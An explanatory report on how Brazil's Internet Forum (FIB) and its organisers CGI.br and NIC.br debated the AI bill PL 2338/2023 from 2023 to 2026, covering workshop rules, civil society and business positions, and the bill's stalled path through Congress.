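# The Fórum da Internet no Brasil and its debates on the AI bill PL 2338/2023

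## The forum, its organisers and the AI bill

The Fórum da Internet no Brasil (FIB) is a yearly public meeting on internet governance, the rules, standards and institutions that shape how the internet works in Brazil. The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br) convenes it, and NIC.br, a non-profit organisation, runs it. Since 2023 its sessions have included debates on PL 2338/2023, a bill (*projeto de lei*, or PL) that would become Brazil's general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, received it in March 2025, and there was no news of a vote there by early December 2026.

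The forum has no formal role in the legislative process, and CGI.br cannot pass or amend bills, so any effect the debates had on the bill must have come through persuasion. It therefore matters who gets onto a panel and who records its recommendations.

### CGI.br and NIC.br

CGI.br is much older than the forum. Santos (2019), in *CGI.br e a governança da Internet no Brasil*, traces it to an interministerial order of 31 May 1995, which a presidential decree altered eight years later. That decree, *Decreto nº 4.829, de 3 de setembro de 2003* (Presidência da República, 2003), provides for 21 members. Eight come from federal ministries and agencies, and one from the state governments' science secretaries. Business elects four, the third sector (the Brazilian term for non-profit and civil society organisations) another four, and the scientific and technological community three. The science ministry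 picks an internet expert for the last seat.

The eleven elected members outnumber the government's nine, but the science ministry coordinates the committee. Associations, not individuals, elect the eleven by open ballot for three-year terms. Four business segments have one seat each: internet providers, telecoms operators, hardware and software makers, and companies that simply use the internet.

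Article 1 of the decree gives CGI.br nine powers. It may set strategic guidelines for the use and development of the internet in Brazil, and guidelines for relations between government and society in running domain names and IP addresses. It may propose research programmes, promote studies and recommend technical standards. It may also coordinate work on proposals for regulating internet activities, and deliberate on questions about internet services that others refer to it. Outside the management of the .br domain, these powers are mostly advisory. No article lets CGI.br fine a company or gives it a role in passing bills. The decree dates from 2003 and does not mention artificial intelligence, so CGI.br's case for speaking on the subject rests on AI's overlap with the internet.

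CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 19 de junho de 2026* (2026), the minutes of an ordinary monthly meeting, illustrates the committee's advisory work. Members approved a technical note on the blocking of online applications and comments for a consultation by the ANPD, the data protection agency, on how to apply a 2025 law protecting children online. One member had been invited to a public hearing on a cybersecurity bill in the Senate. Members put off deciding whether to comment on the bill until they could read the text from the rapporteur, the legislator who drafts the version a legislative committee votes on. Renata Mielli, who coordinates CGI.br for the science ministry, saw such prior consultation as recognition of CGI.br's role under the decree, though an agency or senator who asks for its opinion remains free to ignore it.

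The decree also allows a private non-profit to handle domain name registration, and NIC.br does that work. It also supplies CGI.br's staff. Under its advisory office to CGI.br, NIC.br's *Relatório de atividades 2025* lists the committee's twelve ordinary meetings, its public notes, its contributions to policy processes and the fifteenth forum. The office that supports CGI.br when it takes a position on a law therefore also works on the forum, so a recommendation from a panel in May can easily reach the people who prepare CGI.br's texts.

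### How the forum works

The forum began in 2011 and moves from city to city. Belém, in the Amazonian state of Pará, hosted the third edition in 2013 and the sixteenth (FIB16) in May 2026. FIB15 met in Salvador, on the north-eastern coast, in May 2025. Hartmut Glaser, CGI.br's executive secretary, defends the moves as a way to draw most participants from the host region. This was the case in 2013, when 525 of the 778 participants in Belém came from Pará, according to CGI.br's *15ª edição do Fórum da Internet no Brasil*.

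Attendance has since about doubled, if one counts people who follow online. FIB15 had 1,548 participants, with the scientific and technological community far ahead of the other sectors:

| Sector at FIB15 | In person | Remote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technological community | 307 | 379 | 686 |
| Government | 174 | 149 | 323 |
| Business | 176 | 101 | 277 |
| Third sector | 213 | 49 | 262 |
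| All | 870 | 678 | 1,548 |

CGI.br's slide mistakenly gives totals of 386 for the scientific community and 177 for business; the columns beside them add up to 686 and 277. A preliminary count for FIB16 was 1,506, including in-person and remote participation. In *16º Fórum da Internet no Brasil* (2025), CGI.br calls the event the largest national internet governance forum in the world.

Workshops are the core of the programme, and the public proposes them. CGI.br adopted an open call in 2017, according to its *Chamada de Workshops* (2021), and already required a panellist from every sector. Under the current rules, set out in CGI.br's *Chamada para submissão de propostas de workshops ao FIB16* (2025), a workshop lasts 90 minutes and has at most six people on stage. At least one speaker must come from each of four sectors: government, business, the third sector, and the scientific and technological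 community. People in internet governance call this a multistakeholder format. NIC.br offers domestic flights and a lodging allowance for up to six people per workshop, including one speaker per sector, which makes the rule much easier to meet in a city like Belém.

The government sector includes the executive, Congress, the courts, public prosecutors, regulators, state-owned companies and intergovernmental bodies, at federal, state or municipal level. A panel on PL 2338/2023 can therefore satisfy the rule with an official from a ministry or the ANPD, even if no one from Congress takes part. Employers' federations count as business and trade unions as third sector.

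Eight reviewers from outside CGI.br and NIC.br, two from each of the four sectors, judge each workshop proposal on its relevance to internet governance, its quality, the diversity of its participants and its plan for involving the audience. The reviewers do not know who proposed the workshop, the proposers do not know who reviewed it, and the reviewers do not know one another. CGI.br makes the final decision, which cannot be appealed. CGI.br's members and the reviewers may not propose workshops, although the organisations they belong to may, and no organisation can have more than two workshops on the programme. The same limit and ban applied in an earlier call (CGI.br, 2022).

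Competition for places has grown. In 2021 CGI.br received 65 proposals and chose 20. For FIB16 it received 151, and 27 workshops took place.

Equal representation on panels does not give each sector equal influence over the subjects discussed. Of the 42 proposers and co-proposers of the workshops selected for FIB15, 16 came from business, 11 from the scientific community, 10 from the third sector and 5 from government. Business therefore made up 38 per cent of this group, but only about 18 per cent of the participants that year. These figures cover a single year and all topics, not just AI, but they are a reason to check who proposed a session before treating its question as neutral.

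CGI.br opened the call for FIB16 on 18 July 2025 and closed it in early September, for a forum at the end of May 2026. Organisers therefore settled on their subject and speakers more than eight months ahead, so a session on a bill that Congress is still rewriting can easily be out of date by the time it takes place.

The public call covers only workshops, so the main sessions, three each at FIB15 and FIB16, do not go through the anonymous review. The programme also has "day zero" sessions before the forum proper, and CGI.br has used that slot for a subject on which it was preparing its own position.

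Apart from the recording, most of the information available about a session comes from its organisers. Each workshop names a person to write its report, and the organisers must file a short version within a week of the forum's end. If they don't, the proposer cannot enter the next year's call. In 2022, CGI.br allowed 30 days. A longer report, such as Aguiar (2025) on the workshop *Doutor, meu filho tá viciado em internet, e agora?*, identifies the proposers and gives each panellist's role, organisation and sector.

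After the forum, CGI.br condenses the short reports into a *Recado*, or "message". CGI.br's *Recado FIB16* (2026) draws on reports from the 27 workshops and three main sessions, grouped under seven themes, and is intended as input for CGI.br's later discussions and for everyone else in the field. CGI.br presents the contents as the panellists' positions. A recommendation in a Recado has therefore been summarised twice, first by the people who chose the topic and invited the speakers, and does not reflect a vote of the 1,500 or so participants. It is decent evidence of what a panel discussed, but weak evidence of what "the forum" or a whole sector thinks.

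### What the Senate's text contains

PL 2338/2023 regulates AI by risk. Campos Thomaz's *Projeto de lei sobre inteligência artificial no Brasil* (2023), a law firm's memo on the original text, describes the bill as largely inspired by European legislation. According to the memo, the developer classifies its own system, and its obligations depend on the class. In the version the Senate approved, the classification depends on the system's impact on human life and fundamental rights, as Brasil de Fato reported in *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024).

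The bill would ban systems of excessive risk. Vilela, writing in BSB Capital, gives as examples weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and systems that predict crimes. Public bodies would also face a ban on certain systems that classify or rank people, according to Brasil de Fato. High-risk systems, such as those in health care and security, would remain legal under stricter duties of transparency, safety and human oversight. Vilela also lists medium and low risk levels, which neither the bans nor these stricter duties cover.

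A draft that circulated in the Senate before the final deal would have required developers, and companies that deploy someone else's system, to assess the algorithm's impact, act against discriminatory bias and take steps to make the system's results explainable. According to Brasil de Fato, the draft also set rules on liability for damage.

The rights belong to the people an AI system affects, whether or not they chose to use it. As introduced, Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023) would let people contest a decision or prediction that had legal effects or significantly affected their interests. They would also have a right to human participation in decisions, taking into account the context and the state of the technology, and rights to non-discrimination, the correction of bias and privacy. "AI agents", meaning the companies and bodies that supply or operate AI systems, would have to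 explain clearly how to exercise these rights. The Senate later passed a substitute that replaced the whole text, so this list describes only the original bill.

A separate section deals with copyright. Developers who train AI on protected works would have to disclose which ones they used, and rights holders could refuse the use or claim payment. Vilela also mentions protection for people's images and voices. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* reports that a group of artists led by the businesswoman Paula Lavigne met the Senate's president and the government's leader in Congress to argue for this section.

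A new National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), coordinated by the ANPD, would enforce the law. Existing regulators would belong to the SIA and keep the main role in their own fields. The SIA's full powers to make rules, inspect and punish would apply only to economic activities that have no regulator of their own. A bank's supervisor would presumably still oversee the bank's credit model, while software for screening job applicants might well come under the SIA.

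### The bill's route through Congress

In 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of jurists to prepare a replacement for the AI bills then pending. He introduced PL 2338/2023 in May 2023 on the basis of its work. The same year, the Senate created a temporary committee on AI (CTIA) through Request 722, and the committee took up the jurists' report and the related bills. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the agenda for a meeting on 18 June 2024, lists Pacheco's bill alongside PL 21/2020, an older proposal of general principles for AI, and records the arrival of amendments 7 to 55.

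By the end there were nearly 200 amendments. The committee's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, tried and failed to get a vote on an earlier draft. Brasil de Fato, a left-wing newspaper, blamed resistance from the right and lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry. After a deal between the parties, the committee took up the bill again on 5 December 2024, as Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024) record, and approved it without a roll call. The full Senate approved it on 10 December under an urgent procedure, over objections from senators including Hamilton Mourão and Eduardo Girão. Outside groups have since analysed the approved text. One of them, FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, noted that the text could still change.

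The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025 for review under Article 65 of the Constitution. If the Chamber amends the text, it goes back to the Senate, so the two houses have a reason to agree on the wording in advance. A special committee of the Chamber took up the bill, with deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur.

The executive put forward a companion bill, PL 6237/2025, probably for a constitutional reason. Only the president may initiate bills that create or abolish federal ministries and agencies. The Senate's text sets up a regulatory system inside the executive, but a senator introduced it, so it could be challenged in court. A bill from the executive can set up the same system without this problem.

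The vote was then delayed twice. On 9 June 2026, less than two weeks after FIB16 closed, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still drafting his report, and Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, as Startupi reported in *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October Senado Notícias still listed the bill as under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

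The elections passed without a vote on the AI bill. The "big tech bill" in the mid-November headlines is a different bill. It would give the competition authority, Cade, more power over large digital platforms, and Motta expected the vote on it to wait another week, according to Vilanova (2026) in *Votação do PL das big techs deverá ficar para a próxima semana*. Ribeiro was still discussing AI governance in public on 25 November, at an event in Brasília that PB Agora covered in *Aguinaldo Ribeiro debate governança da inteligência artificial e cibersegurança* (2026), and in early December there was no sign of a final report from him.

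## The forums of 2023 and 2024, while the bill was in the Senate

Two forums took place during the nineteen months the Senate worked on the bill. FIB13 opened in Uberlândia, Minas Gerais, on 30 May 2023, less than a month after Pacheco introduced the bill. The organisers had presumably planned their panels around the jurists' draft of December 2022. FIB14 followed in Curitiba a year later, just after the Senate committee's rapporteur published a rewritten text.

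Between the two forums, both sides put their cases in writing. Business groups wanted each sector's regulator to handle AI in its own field, without fixed risk categories. The civil society coalition Direitos na Rede ("Rights on the Network") wanted a general law with rights that people could enforce.

### The "majority world" workshop

The Instituto de Referência em Internet e Sociedade (IRIS), an independent research centre founded in 2015, organised a workshop in Uberlândia on regulating AI with "the majority of the world" in mind. "Majority world" is an alternative to "developing countries" that emphasises that most people live there. The workshop's subtitle referred to *compromissos* between innovation, ethics and technodiversity, the idea that societies can develop technology in different ways.

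The panel had one speaker from each sector:

| Sector | Speaker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Ciro Ferreira | Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Business | Rosi Teixeira | Thoughtworks, a software consultancy |
| Third sector | Clarissa Mendes Gonçalves | IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife |
| Scientific and technological community | Danielle Costa | Federal University of Pará (UFPA) |

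Fernanda Rodrigues of IRIS moderated and her colleague Rafaela Ferreira was the rapporteur, here meaning the person who writes up the session. They had planned from the start to turn the discussion into a contribution to the debate on AI regulation, and IRIS published it that December. Under their full surnames, Silva and Silva (2023), in *Contribuições para a regulação de IA no Brasil*, drew five points from the panel:

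1. Regulation does not stop innovation. Well-written rules can help developers, users and lawyers understand how to build and use AI responsibly.
2. People of different races, genders and regions should have a leading part in the debate. They should also take part in making AI systems, from the choice of goals and data to testing, monitoring and updates.
3. AI has technical, sociological and political sides, so the people who design the rules need knowledge from several disciplines and sectors.
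4. The law should suit Brazil's history and social conditions. Brazil lacks infrastructure for developing its own AI, and many people still need "meaningful connectivity", an internet connection good enough to be useful.
5. Brazil should learn critically from its own earlier laws and from countries beyond the United States and Europe. It should choose tools that let the public examine AI systems periodically, preferably both online and in person. Examples from the panel were transparency reports, impact assessments and audits.

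Silva and Silva warn that this is the organisers' reading and that the panellists do not necessarily hold these views. They don't attribute any of the points to a particular speaker, so it is unclear from their paper whether Teixeira, the only speaker from a company, had doubts about audits, or what Ciro Ferreira thought of the call to look beyond the United States and Europe.

*Compromissos* can mean either compromises or commitments. The five points are closer to commitments, because it is hard to find anything in them that a participant conceded. A compromise on impact assessments, which take companies time and money, might have settled which firms were exempt, who would read the results and whether a bad result should keep a product off the market. The points also don't cover the bill's most disputed parts, such as which uses to ban and which to treat as high risk. Both a senator who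 wanted only a statement of principles and one who supported Pacheco's bill could have accepted most of the list.

The second point is the most demanding. The panel's organisers wanted marginalised groups involved while a developer is still deciding what a system is for, rather than only consulted on a finished system or a draft law. But the paper does not specify who would have to involve them or whether this would be a legal duty.

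By December Senator Marcos Pontes had put forward a substitute text, and Silva and Silva connect their points to it. They credit the text to the Senate's AI committee, but the committee's rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes, and the committee did not approve any text until a year later. They do not compare their five points with Pontes's articles or suggest wording of their own.

### The strategy workshop and LAPIN's case for the bill

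Another workshop in Uberlândia dealt with the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), which the science ministry published in 2021. A government strategy can direct public programmes and money, but only a law can give people the right to contest a decision or let a regulator fine a company. The moderator was Cynthia Picolo, executive director of the public policy and internet research group LAPIN, and the rapporteur was her colleague Gabriela Buarque.

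Two months later, Picolo and Buarque gave their own view of the bill in a technical note that LAPIN wrote for Direitos na Rede, with José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira as third author. (Picolo signed it with her full surname, Azevedo.) The note presents a civil society position, not the panel's conclusions. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) support the bill, as Direitos na Rede had already done in an open letter on 14 June, twelve days after FIB13 closed. They like that the bill combines risk rules with individual rights, and want it to be stricter.

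Much of their case rests on a comparison with PL 21/2020, the older bill of general principles, which the Chamber had approved in September 2021 under an urgent procedure. That bill required no algorithmic impact assessment and made developers and operators liable only if they were at fault. Anyone harmed by an AI system would therefore have to prove what the company did wrong, even though, as Azevedo and colleagues point out, such systems can be too complex for their own developers to understand fully.

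Their main objection to Pacheco's text concerned police use of AI. The original bill classified two kinds of police software as high risk: systems that estimate how likely a person is to commit a crime or reoffend, and systems that search large datasets for hidden patterns in crimes. Azevedo and colleagues argue that Congress would in effect be approving these uses by listing them as high risk, since high-risk systems stay legal. They wanted the bill to ban both, along with facial recognition for mass surveillance in public security, whether live or on recorded footage.

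They give several reasons. Police data record where officers have looked for crime in the past, so a system trained on them sends officers back to the same groups, and the new records then seem to confirm the prediction. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial analysis software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ was more accurate for white men than for Black people and women. In Brazil, 56 per cent of people describe themselves as brown or Black. In one police trial in Wales, more than nine in ten of almost 2,500 alerts pointed to an innocent person.

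The Welsh figure makes the software look worse than it is, because even an accurate system will produce mostly false alerts when very few people in a crowd are wanted by the police. But this doesn't help the people it wrongly flags, and a better algorithm would only partly solve the problem.

Azevedo and colleagues make a weaker legal argument against Article 15. The article would have allowed continuous remote biometric identification in public places only under a specific federal law and with a judge's authorisation, and only for serious enough crimes, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress. They argue that the provision on crimes in progress would be unconstitutional, because the Constitution lets police arrest someone caught in the act without a court order. But under Article 15 the judge would authorise the use of the identification system, not the arrest. The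 requirement would still be hard to meet in practice, since police can hardly get a judge's permission while a crime is taking place.

On transparency, the note is far more specific than the IRIS paper. The IRIS panel mentioned audits, while LAPIN drafted clauses that would let the regulator audit a system despite trade secrets, order a company to undergo an outside audit, and accredit research institutions to see audit data. Public bodies would have to publish, for each AI system they use, how it works, who supplied it, what it cost, who can see the data and how to contest its use. Developers and operators would have to disclose how much energy and water their systems use. The note gives the example of a Google data centre in Uruguay that could take up to 7.6 million litres of water on a summer day, the daily drinking-water consumption of 55,000 people.

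They also proposed that the law presume any individual subject to an automated decision to be the vulnerable party, citing earlier work by IP.rec, Gonçalves's employer. So at least one organisation on the IRIS panel had a worked-out position close to that of Direitos na Rede.

Picolo returned to the subject in *Fala,CDR!* (2023), the December newsletter of Coalizão Direitos na Rede. She argued that an AI law needs transparency mechanisms, safeguards and an enforcement system that can hold companies responsible when they violate rights. She also said the law should consider AI's opportunities, which the business side often accused the bill of neglecting.

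### The business case for regulation by sector

Business groups replied on 7 November 2023 in an open letter from the Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial. Its thirteen members included the Brazilian software companies' association ABES, the trade federation Fecomércio SP and the free-market think tank Instituto Millenium. The coalition asked the Senate committee to extend its work, carry out a regulatory impact analysis and use PL 21/2020 as a reference.

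Demi Getschko, who then headed NIC.br and held the internet expert's seat on CGI.br, also signed. He signed only as a professor at the Catholic university PUC-SP, so his signature did not commit NIC.br or CGI.br. Still, it suggests that not everyone behind the forum wanted the bill to pass as it stood.

The coalition's best example is aviation, where the civil aviation agency, ANAC, issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances between 2006 and 2023. ANAC's staff know how aircraft fail and how airlines behave, and the coalition questions why another body should supervise AI in aviation. A central AI agency would have to build comparable knowledge of every industry, and companies might wait a long time for its decisions. In its letter, the coalition instead proposes central principles that each regulator would apply to its own field, without the bill's advance classification of risks.

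This works well where the regulator is strong. It works badly in the area that worried LAPIN most, because no agency like ANAC licenses the software that police use. A ban also has to identify the banned use in advance, so a law without categories could not contain the prohibitions that Direitos na Rede wanted. The coalition might answer that Congress could ban a few uses in separate laws, but it does not propose any in its letter.

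Both sides disliked the bill's list of high-risk uses. The business coalition thought the list was too rigid and would soon be out of date, while LAPIN thought it would give dangerous systems a legal basis.

They also differed on liability. The business coalition quotes a British government white paper to argue that regulators should allocate responsibility sector by sector, because many companies may have contributed to one AI system. That is a fair point about supply chains, but it doesn't answer the objection to PL 21/2020, the bill the coalition recommends, which is that an injured person would have to find the fault inside a system that only the companies can access.

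Some of the letter's economic evidence is thin. The coalition says that generative AI could raise Brazil's productivity by about 1.5 percentage points over ten years, but it cites a Goldman Sachs article about the world economy. It also notes that none of the top seven countries in an AI ranking is in the European Union. The EU's AI Act was not yet in force, so the ranking could not show how such a law affects innovation. At most, it suggests that Europe was already behind for other reasons.

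The argument for delay was stronger in November 2023. The jurists had delivered their report in December 2022, within days of ChatGPT's release, and had little chance to consider generative AI. LAPIN gave the subject its own chapter, which suggests that it saw a gap too. The EU was still negotiating the law that had inspired Brazil's bill. The coalition wanted senators to wait for the G7's Hiroshima process on AI rules and for two international technical standards, ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005. It also offered President Biden's executive order on AI, then eight days old, as a model of regulation by sector.

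The IRIS panel in Uberlândia took place before both the LAPIN note and the business letter, but PL 21/2020 already offered a lighter alternative that someone could have defended. None of the four speakers came from an organisation that later signed the business letter. An employee of a software consultancy can explain what a rule would mean for people who build systems, but wouldn't necessarily argue for the industry as ABES would. The five points include a denial that regulation holds back innovation, but neither the argument that it might nor LAPIN's proposed bans.

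The government's panellist, Ciro Ferreira, also came from the foreign affairs ministry, and the panel had nobody from the bodies that would have had to write or enforce the rules, such as Congress, the ANPD or a sector regulator like ANAC. At the strategy workshop, both the moderator and the rapporteur came from the organisation that wrote Direitos na Rede's note. That is a reason to read the workshop's summary with care, though it doesn't mean that they ran the session unfairly.

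The panel and the business coalition did agree that Brazil should develop AI and not just buy it. The coalition pointed to Sabiá, a language model trained in Portuguese, and to the use of Brazilian data on soil, climate and wildlife. The IRIS panel's organisers worried more about the infrastructure Brazil lacked. They also disagreed about where to look for guidance. The coalition looked to the G7 and the EU–US dialogue, while the IRIS organisers looked to countries outside both.

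### Curitiba, May 2024

CGI.br held FIB14 in Curitiba, in southern Brazil, from 21 to 24 May 2024. It also served as Brazil's preparatory meeting for the United Nations' yearly Internet Governance Forum.

By the time FIB14 opened, most of the reasons for waiting to legislate no longer applied. The G7 had finished its framework in December 2023, ISO/IEC 42001 had come out the same month, and EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on the forum's opening day. Only ISO/IEC 42005 was still unpublished, and it came out a year later. The business coalition could still argue for regulation by sector, but it could no longer argue that Brazil would be legislating ahead of everyone else.

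One of the forum's panels discussed the preliminary substitute for the bill that Gomes had released on 24 April. Civil society groups had sent him their response on 9 May, in a letter that Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) published. They acknowledged that he had tried to keep a risk-based approach. The signatories included the anti-facial-recognition campaign *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Take my face out of your sights"), the Criminal Justice Network, and a research group at the federal public defenders' school. The coalition's choice of allies suggests that policing was still its main concern nine months after LAPIN's note.

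Another workshop approached the bill through data protection. According to the session's report, which NIC.br hosts, the organisers gave the panellists fictional cases to work through, which makes it harder to discuss only general principles. They regarded data protection as inseparable from AI regulation because generative AI depends on collecting and processing data. They wanted to examine closely where the 2018 data protection law (LGPD) would overlap with the AI law still in preparation.

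One of their questions was whether anyone may use whatever is public on the internet without specific consent, which matters greatly to companies that train models on web pages. The LGPD only partly settles this. It waives consent for data that people have made manifestly public, but they keep their rights over the data, and whoever uses publicly accessible data must consider why it was made available. Someone who posts a photo for friends, for example, has hardly agreed to its use in training a face recognition system. The law doesn't settle how a developer could respect that purpose across billions of pages, or how someone could have their data removed from a finished model.

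The workshop also addressed whether ticking a box to accept a service's terms counts as explicit consent. The LGPD requires consent to be free, informed and unambiguous, and few people who tick such a box could describe what a model developer will do with their data.

Both camps could find support in these cases. The LGPD is a general law with individual rights and a single national agency, much like the law that Direitos na Rede wanted for AI, and Brazilian companies had adapted to it. But it already covers part of what an AI law would regulate. The business coalition saw this as a reason to let existing authorities such as the ANPD act first.

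## The forums of 2025 and 2026, while the bill was in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber's special committee held 12 public hearings on the bill between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to the digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). CGI.br had scheduled that year's forum, FIB15, for 27 to 30 May (*Guia para preenchimento do formulário de submissão*, 2024). People who worked out a position at the forum in Salvador therefore had four months to take it to the deputies before the hearings ended. When FIB16 opened in Belém a year later, the hearings were over and the rapporteur's text had not yet come out.

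### Salvador and the environmental cost of AI

At FIB15, IP.rec and CPA Amazônia organised a workshop on the undisclosed environmental impact of AI. IP.rec, a Recife institute, had provided the third-sector speaker for the "majority world" panel two years earlier. Large AI models use a lot of electricity, and the data centres that run them often need water for cooling, but companies have little reason to publish the figures. Without those figures, a town cannot tell how much a new data centre would take from its water supply.

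In 2023, LAPIN had already proposed a legal duty to disclose energy and water use. Such a duty is hard to fit into PL 2338/2023, which classifies systems by their risk to people. A chatbot that suggests recipes poses little risk to rights, but it may use far more power than a small model that scores loan applicants, which could well count as high risk. A disclosure rule for high-risk systems alone would therefore miss much of the consumption. It would make more sense to base the rule on the size of the model or the data centre.

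IP.rec also took part in the Chamber's work on the bill. Its founder and director, André Lucas Fernandes, addressed the special committee at a hearing on copyright, governance, innovation and sustainability. In his slides, *Audiência Pública*, he based his case on three IP.rec reports that the institute planned to send to the committee. IP.rec's participation is hard to credit to the forum, since the institute had its own research and would probably have gone to the Chamber anyway.

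By 2026 much of the environmental debate had moved from the AI bill to data centres. The digital sovereignty section of CGI.br's Recado for FIB16 recommends a federal law that would allow new data centres only if they use renewable energy and closed-loop cooling, with priority for the North and Northeast. Closed-loop cooling reuses water instead of letting it evaporate, but it usually needs more electricity, so it makes sense to impose both conditions together.

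Congress was already considering PL 278/2026, a bill offering tax breaks for data centres. Data Privacy Brasil argued, in a notice collected on its staff page *Paula Uematsu*, that companies should publish their environmental impacts in return for the lost public revenue. This would be easier to enforce than a general duty in an AI law, because a company would have to disclose its impacts to get the tax break. But it would not cover data centres abroad, which run many of the models Brazilians use.

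Panellists in Belém also discussed the mines that supply minerals for the internet's hardware, some of them on Indigenous land that the state has not demarcated. The Recado proposes making supply chains transparent and regulating mining with the methodology of the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which helps companies set targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. A mining company could meet its target while operating on land that an Indigenous people claims, so the SBTi methodology doesn't really address the complaint about land.

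### Belém and the rules that came first

According to Data Privacy Brasil, FIB16 brought members of Congress together with researchers, business and civil society. One panel dealt with Congress's role in regulating AI. Data Privacy Brasil, which took part, asked how to regulate AI and the large technology platforms without giving up sovereignty, rights or Brazil's own economic development. Nearly everyone in the 2023 dispute would have accepted these aims, but the two camps disagreed about what to do when the aims conflict, for example when a strict audit rule makes a Brazilian start-up's product more expensive.

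While the AI bill waited, Brazil had adopted several narrower sets of rules:

- The electoral court approved rules on 2 March 2026 that restrict new AI-generated campaign content from 72 hours before a vote until 24 hours after it.
- A law on children's safety online, known as the ECA Digital, took effect on 17 March.
- Decrees 12.975 and 12.976 of 2026 put into practice a Supreme Court ruling on Article 19 of the Marco Civil, Brazil's 2014 internet law. The article had made platforms liable for most users' posts only if they ignored a court order to remove them, and the court found it partly unconstitutional.

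These rules covered some of the AI harms people feared most, such as fake campaign videos and sexual deepfakes of children. They left out most of the subjects of PL 2338/2023, including loan decisions, medical software and police systems. They may also have made the general law seem less urgent to deputies, since the cases that made headlines were now regulated.

On 25 May, Data Privacy Brasil and the research group Aláfia Lab ran a side event on elections for just over 50 people. They had recorded 137 cases of AI-generated political content between December 2025 and February 2026, and about two thirds carried no label. A third of the cases came from political actors, including senators and federal deputies who would vote on the AI bill.

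In Paulo Rená's opinion, child protection took up more of the programme than the AI bill did. In *O Tecnobrega da regulação de plataformas*, a column for the technology site TecMundo, he called child protection the forum's basso continuo, present everywhere from the busiest plenaries to the parallel panels (Rená, 2026). He introduces himself as a researcher at IRIS with a doctorate in law in *Governança da Internet no Brasil e o avanço do debate regulatório*, slides for a hearing in Congress that he signed with his full surname (Santarém, 2026).

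He spoke on two panels about the subject, so he may have noticed it more than others. But one of the three main sessions was about the ECA Digital, and the workshops he lists covered teenagers' attachment to AI companions, the recruitment of young people by extremists, phones in schools and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. CGI.br's figures also lend his view some support, since 24 of the proposed workshops, about 16 per cent, focused on children and adolescents.

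### What the Recado asks for

The Recado's seven themes are digital sovereignty; children and adolescents; connectivity and inclusion; cybersecurity; human rights and citizenship; AI and regulation; and the Amazon, Indigenous peoples and sustainability. Requests about AI appear under most of them. These are the ones closest to the bill:

| Addressed to | Request | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Advance PL 2338/2023, with protection for creators, platform liability and algorithmic transparency | AI and regulation |
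| Congress and the federal government | Make urgent progress on the AI bill | Cybersecurity |
| ANPD and sector regulators | Set requirements for contesting decisions in each sector, use regulatory sandboxes and improve channels for users | AI and regulation |
| Congress and professional associations | Create a collective system for paying creators | AI and regulation; human rights |
| Health ministry, Congress and regulators | Base AI rules on "real risks" | Human rights |
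| AI companies and platforms | Adopt watermarks and ways to authenticate where content came from | Cybersecurity |

The request for platform liability could mean that companies should be liable for harm their AI systems cause, which the bill already covers. It could also mean that social networks should be liable for what they recommend to users. That would reopen the deal that got the bill through the Senate by taking social networks' algorithms off the high-risk list.

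The cybersecurity theme makes a weaker case for the bill than the word "urgent" suggests. Panellists said that criminals use generative AI to alter faces and commit financial fraud, and that scams affect tens of millions of people, most of them young. But these criminals would ignore a requirement to carry out an impact assessment. A law on AI could help indirectly, by making developers label synthetic images or secure their systems, but banks would still need better ways to detect altered faces. The Recado also recommends research on detection.

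#### Paying creators

Panellists objected that AI companies take creative works on a massive scale without the creators' consent and without paying them, which they said concentrates power in a few firms in the United States and China. The Senate's text would already let rights holders refuse the use of their works or claim payment. But a songwriter in Belém can hardly negotiate with a developer in California, who can't sign separate contracts with millions of people.

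The Recado therefore proposes collective management, in which one body collects the money and shares it out. One model is ECAD, the Brazilian office that charges radio stations, venues and others for playing music in public and passes the money on through musicians' associations. The other is a Spanish one-stop office for rights payments.

The comparison with ECAD works for collecting the money but less well for dividing it. A radio station can list the songs it played, but an AI developer may copy a song only once, during training, and it is hard to measure how much that song contributed to the model's later output. A collective body could pay a flat amount per work or pay according to popularity, but each choice would favour different creators. Panellists seem to have seen part of the difficulty, because the human rights theme adds independent audits to trace which works a company used.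 Those audits would not determine how much to pay for each work.

Collective payment also doesn't solve the problem of consent. An illustrator who doesn't want a model to imitate her work gains little from a small yearly payment. Spain's government faced this objection when it proposed collective licences for AI training, and withdrew the plan in early 2025 after many creators protested. A Brazilian system could let people opt out, but the Recado doesn't mention this or say whether membership would be compulsory. It recommends that the authorities keep discussing AI and cultural production after Congress passes the bill, which suggests that panellists didn't expect the law to settle the matter.

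#### Contesting automated decisions

To contest an automated decision, a person has to know that a machine made it, get a reason they can use, and reach someone with the power to change the result. The LGPD already lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated means, but it does not require a human to do the review.

According to the Recado, one of the main obstacles is a mismatch between legal expectations of such systems and what is technically feasible. For example, a lawyer may want to know why a bank refused a loan. If the bank's model combines hundreds of variables, its engineers may only be able to estimate which ones mattered most, and different methods can give different estimates. The Recado also calls for researchers and companies to develop practical frameworks for contesting decisions, so the panellists evidently did not think regulators had a good method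 ready to adopt.

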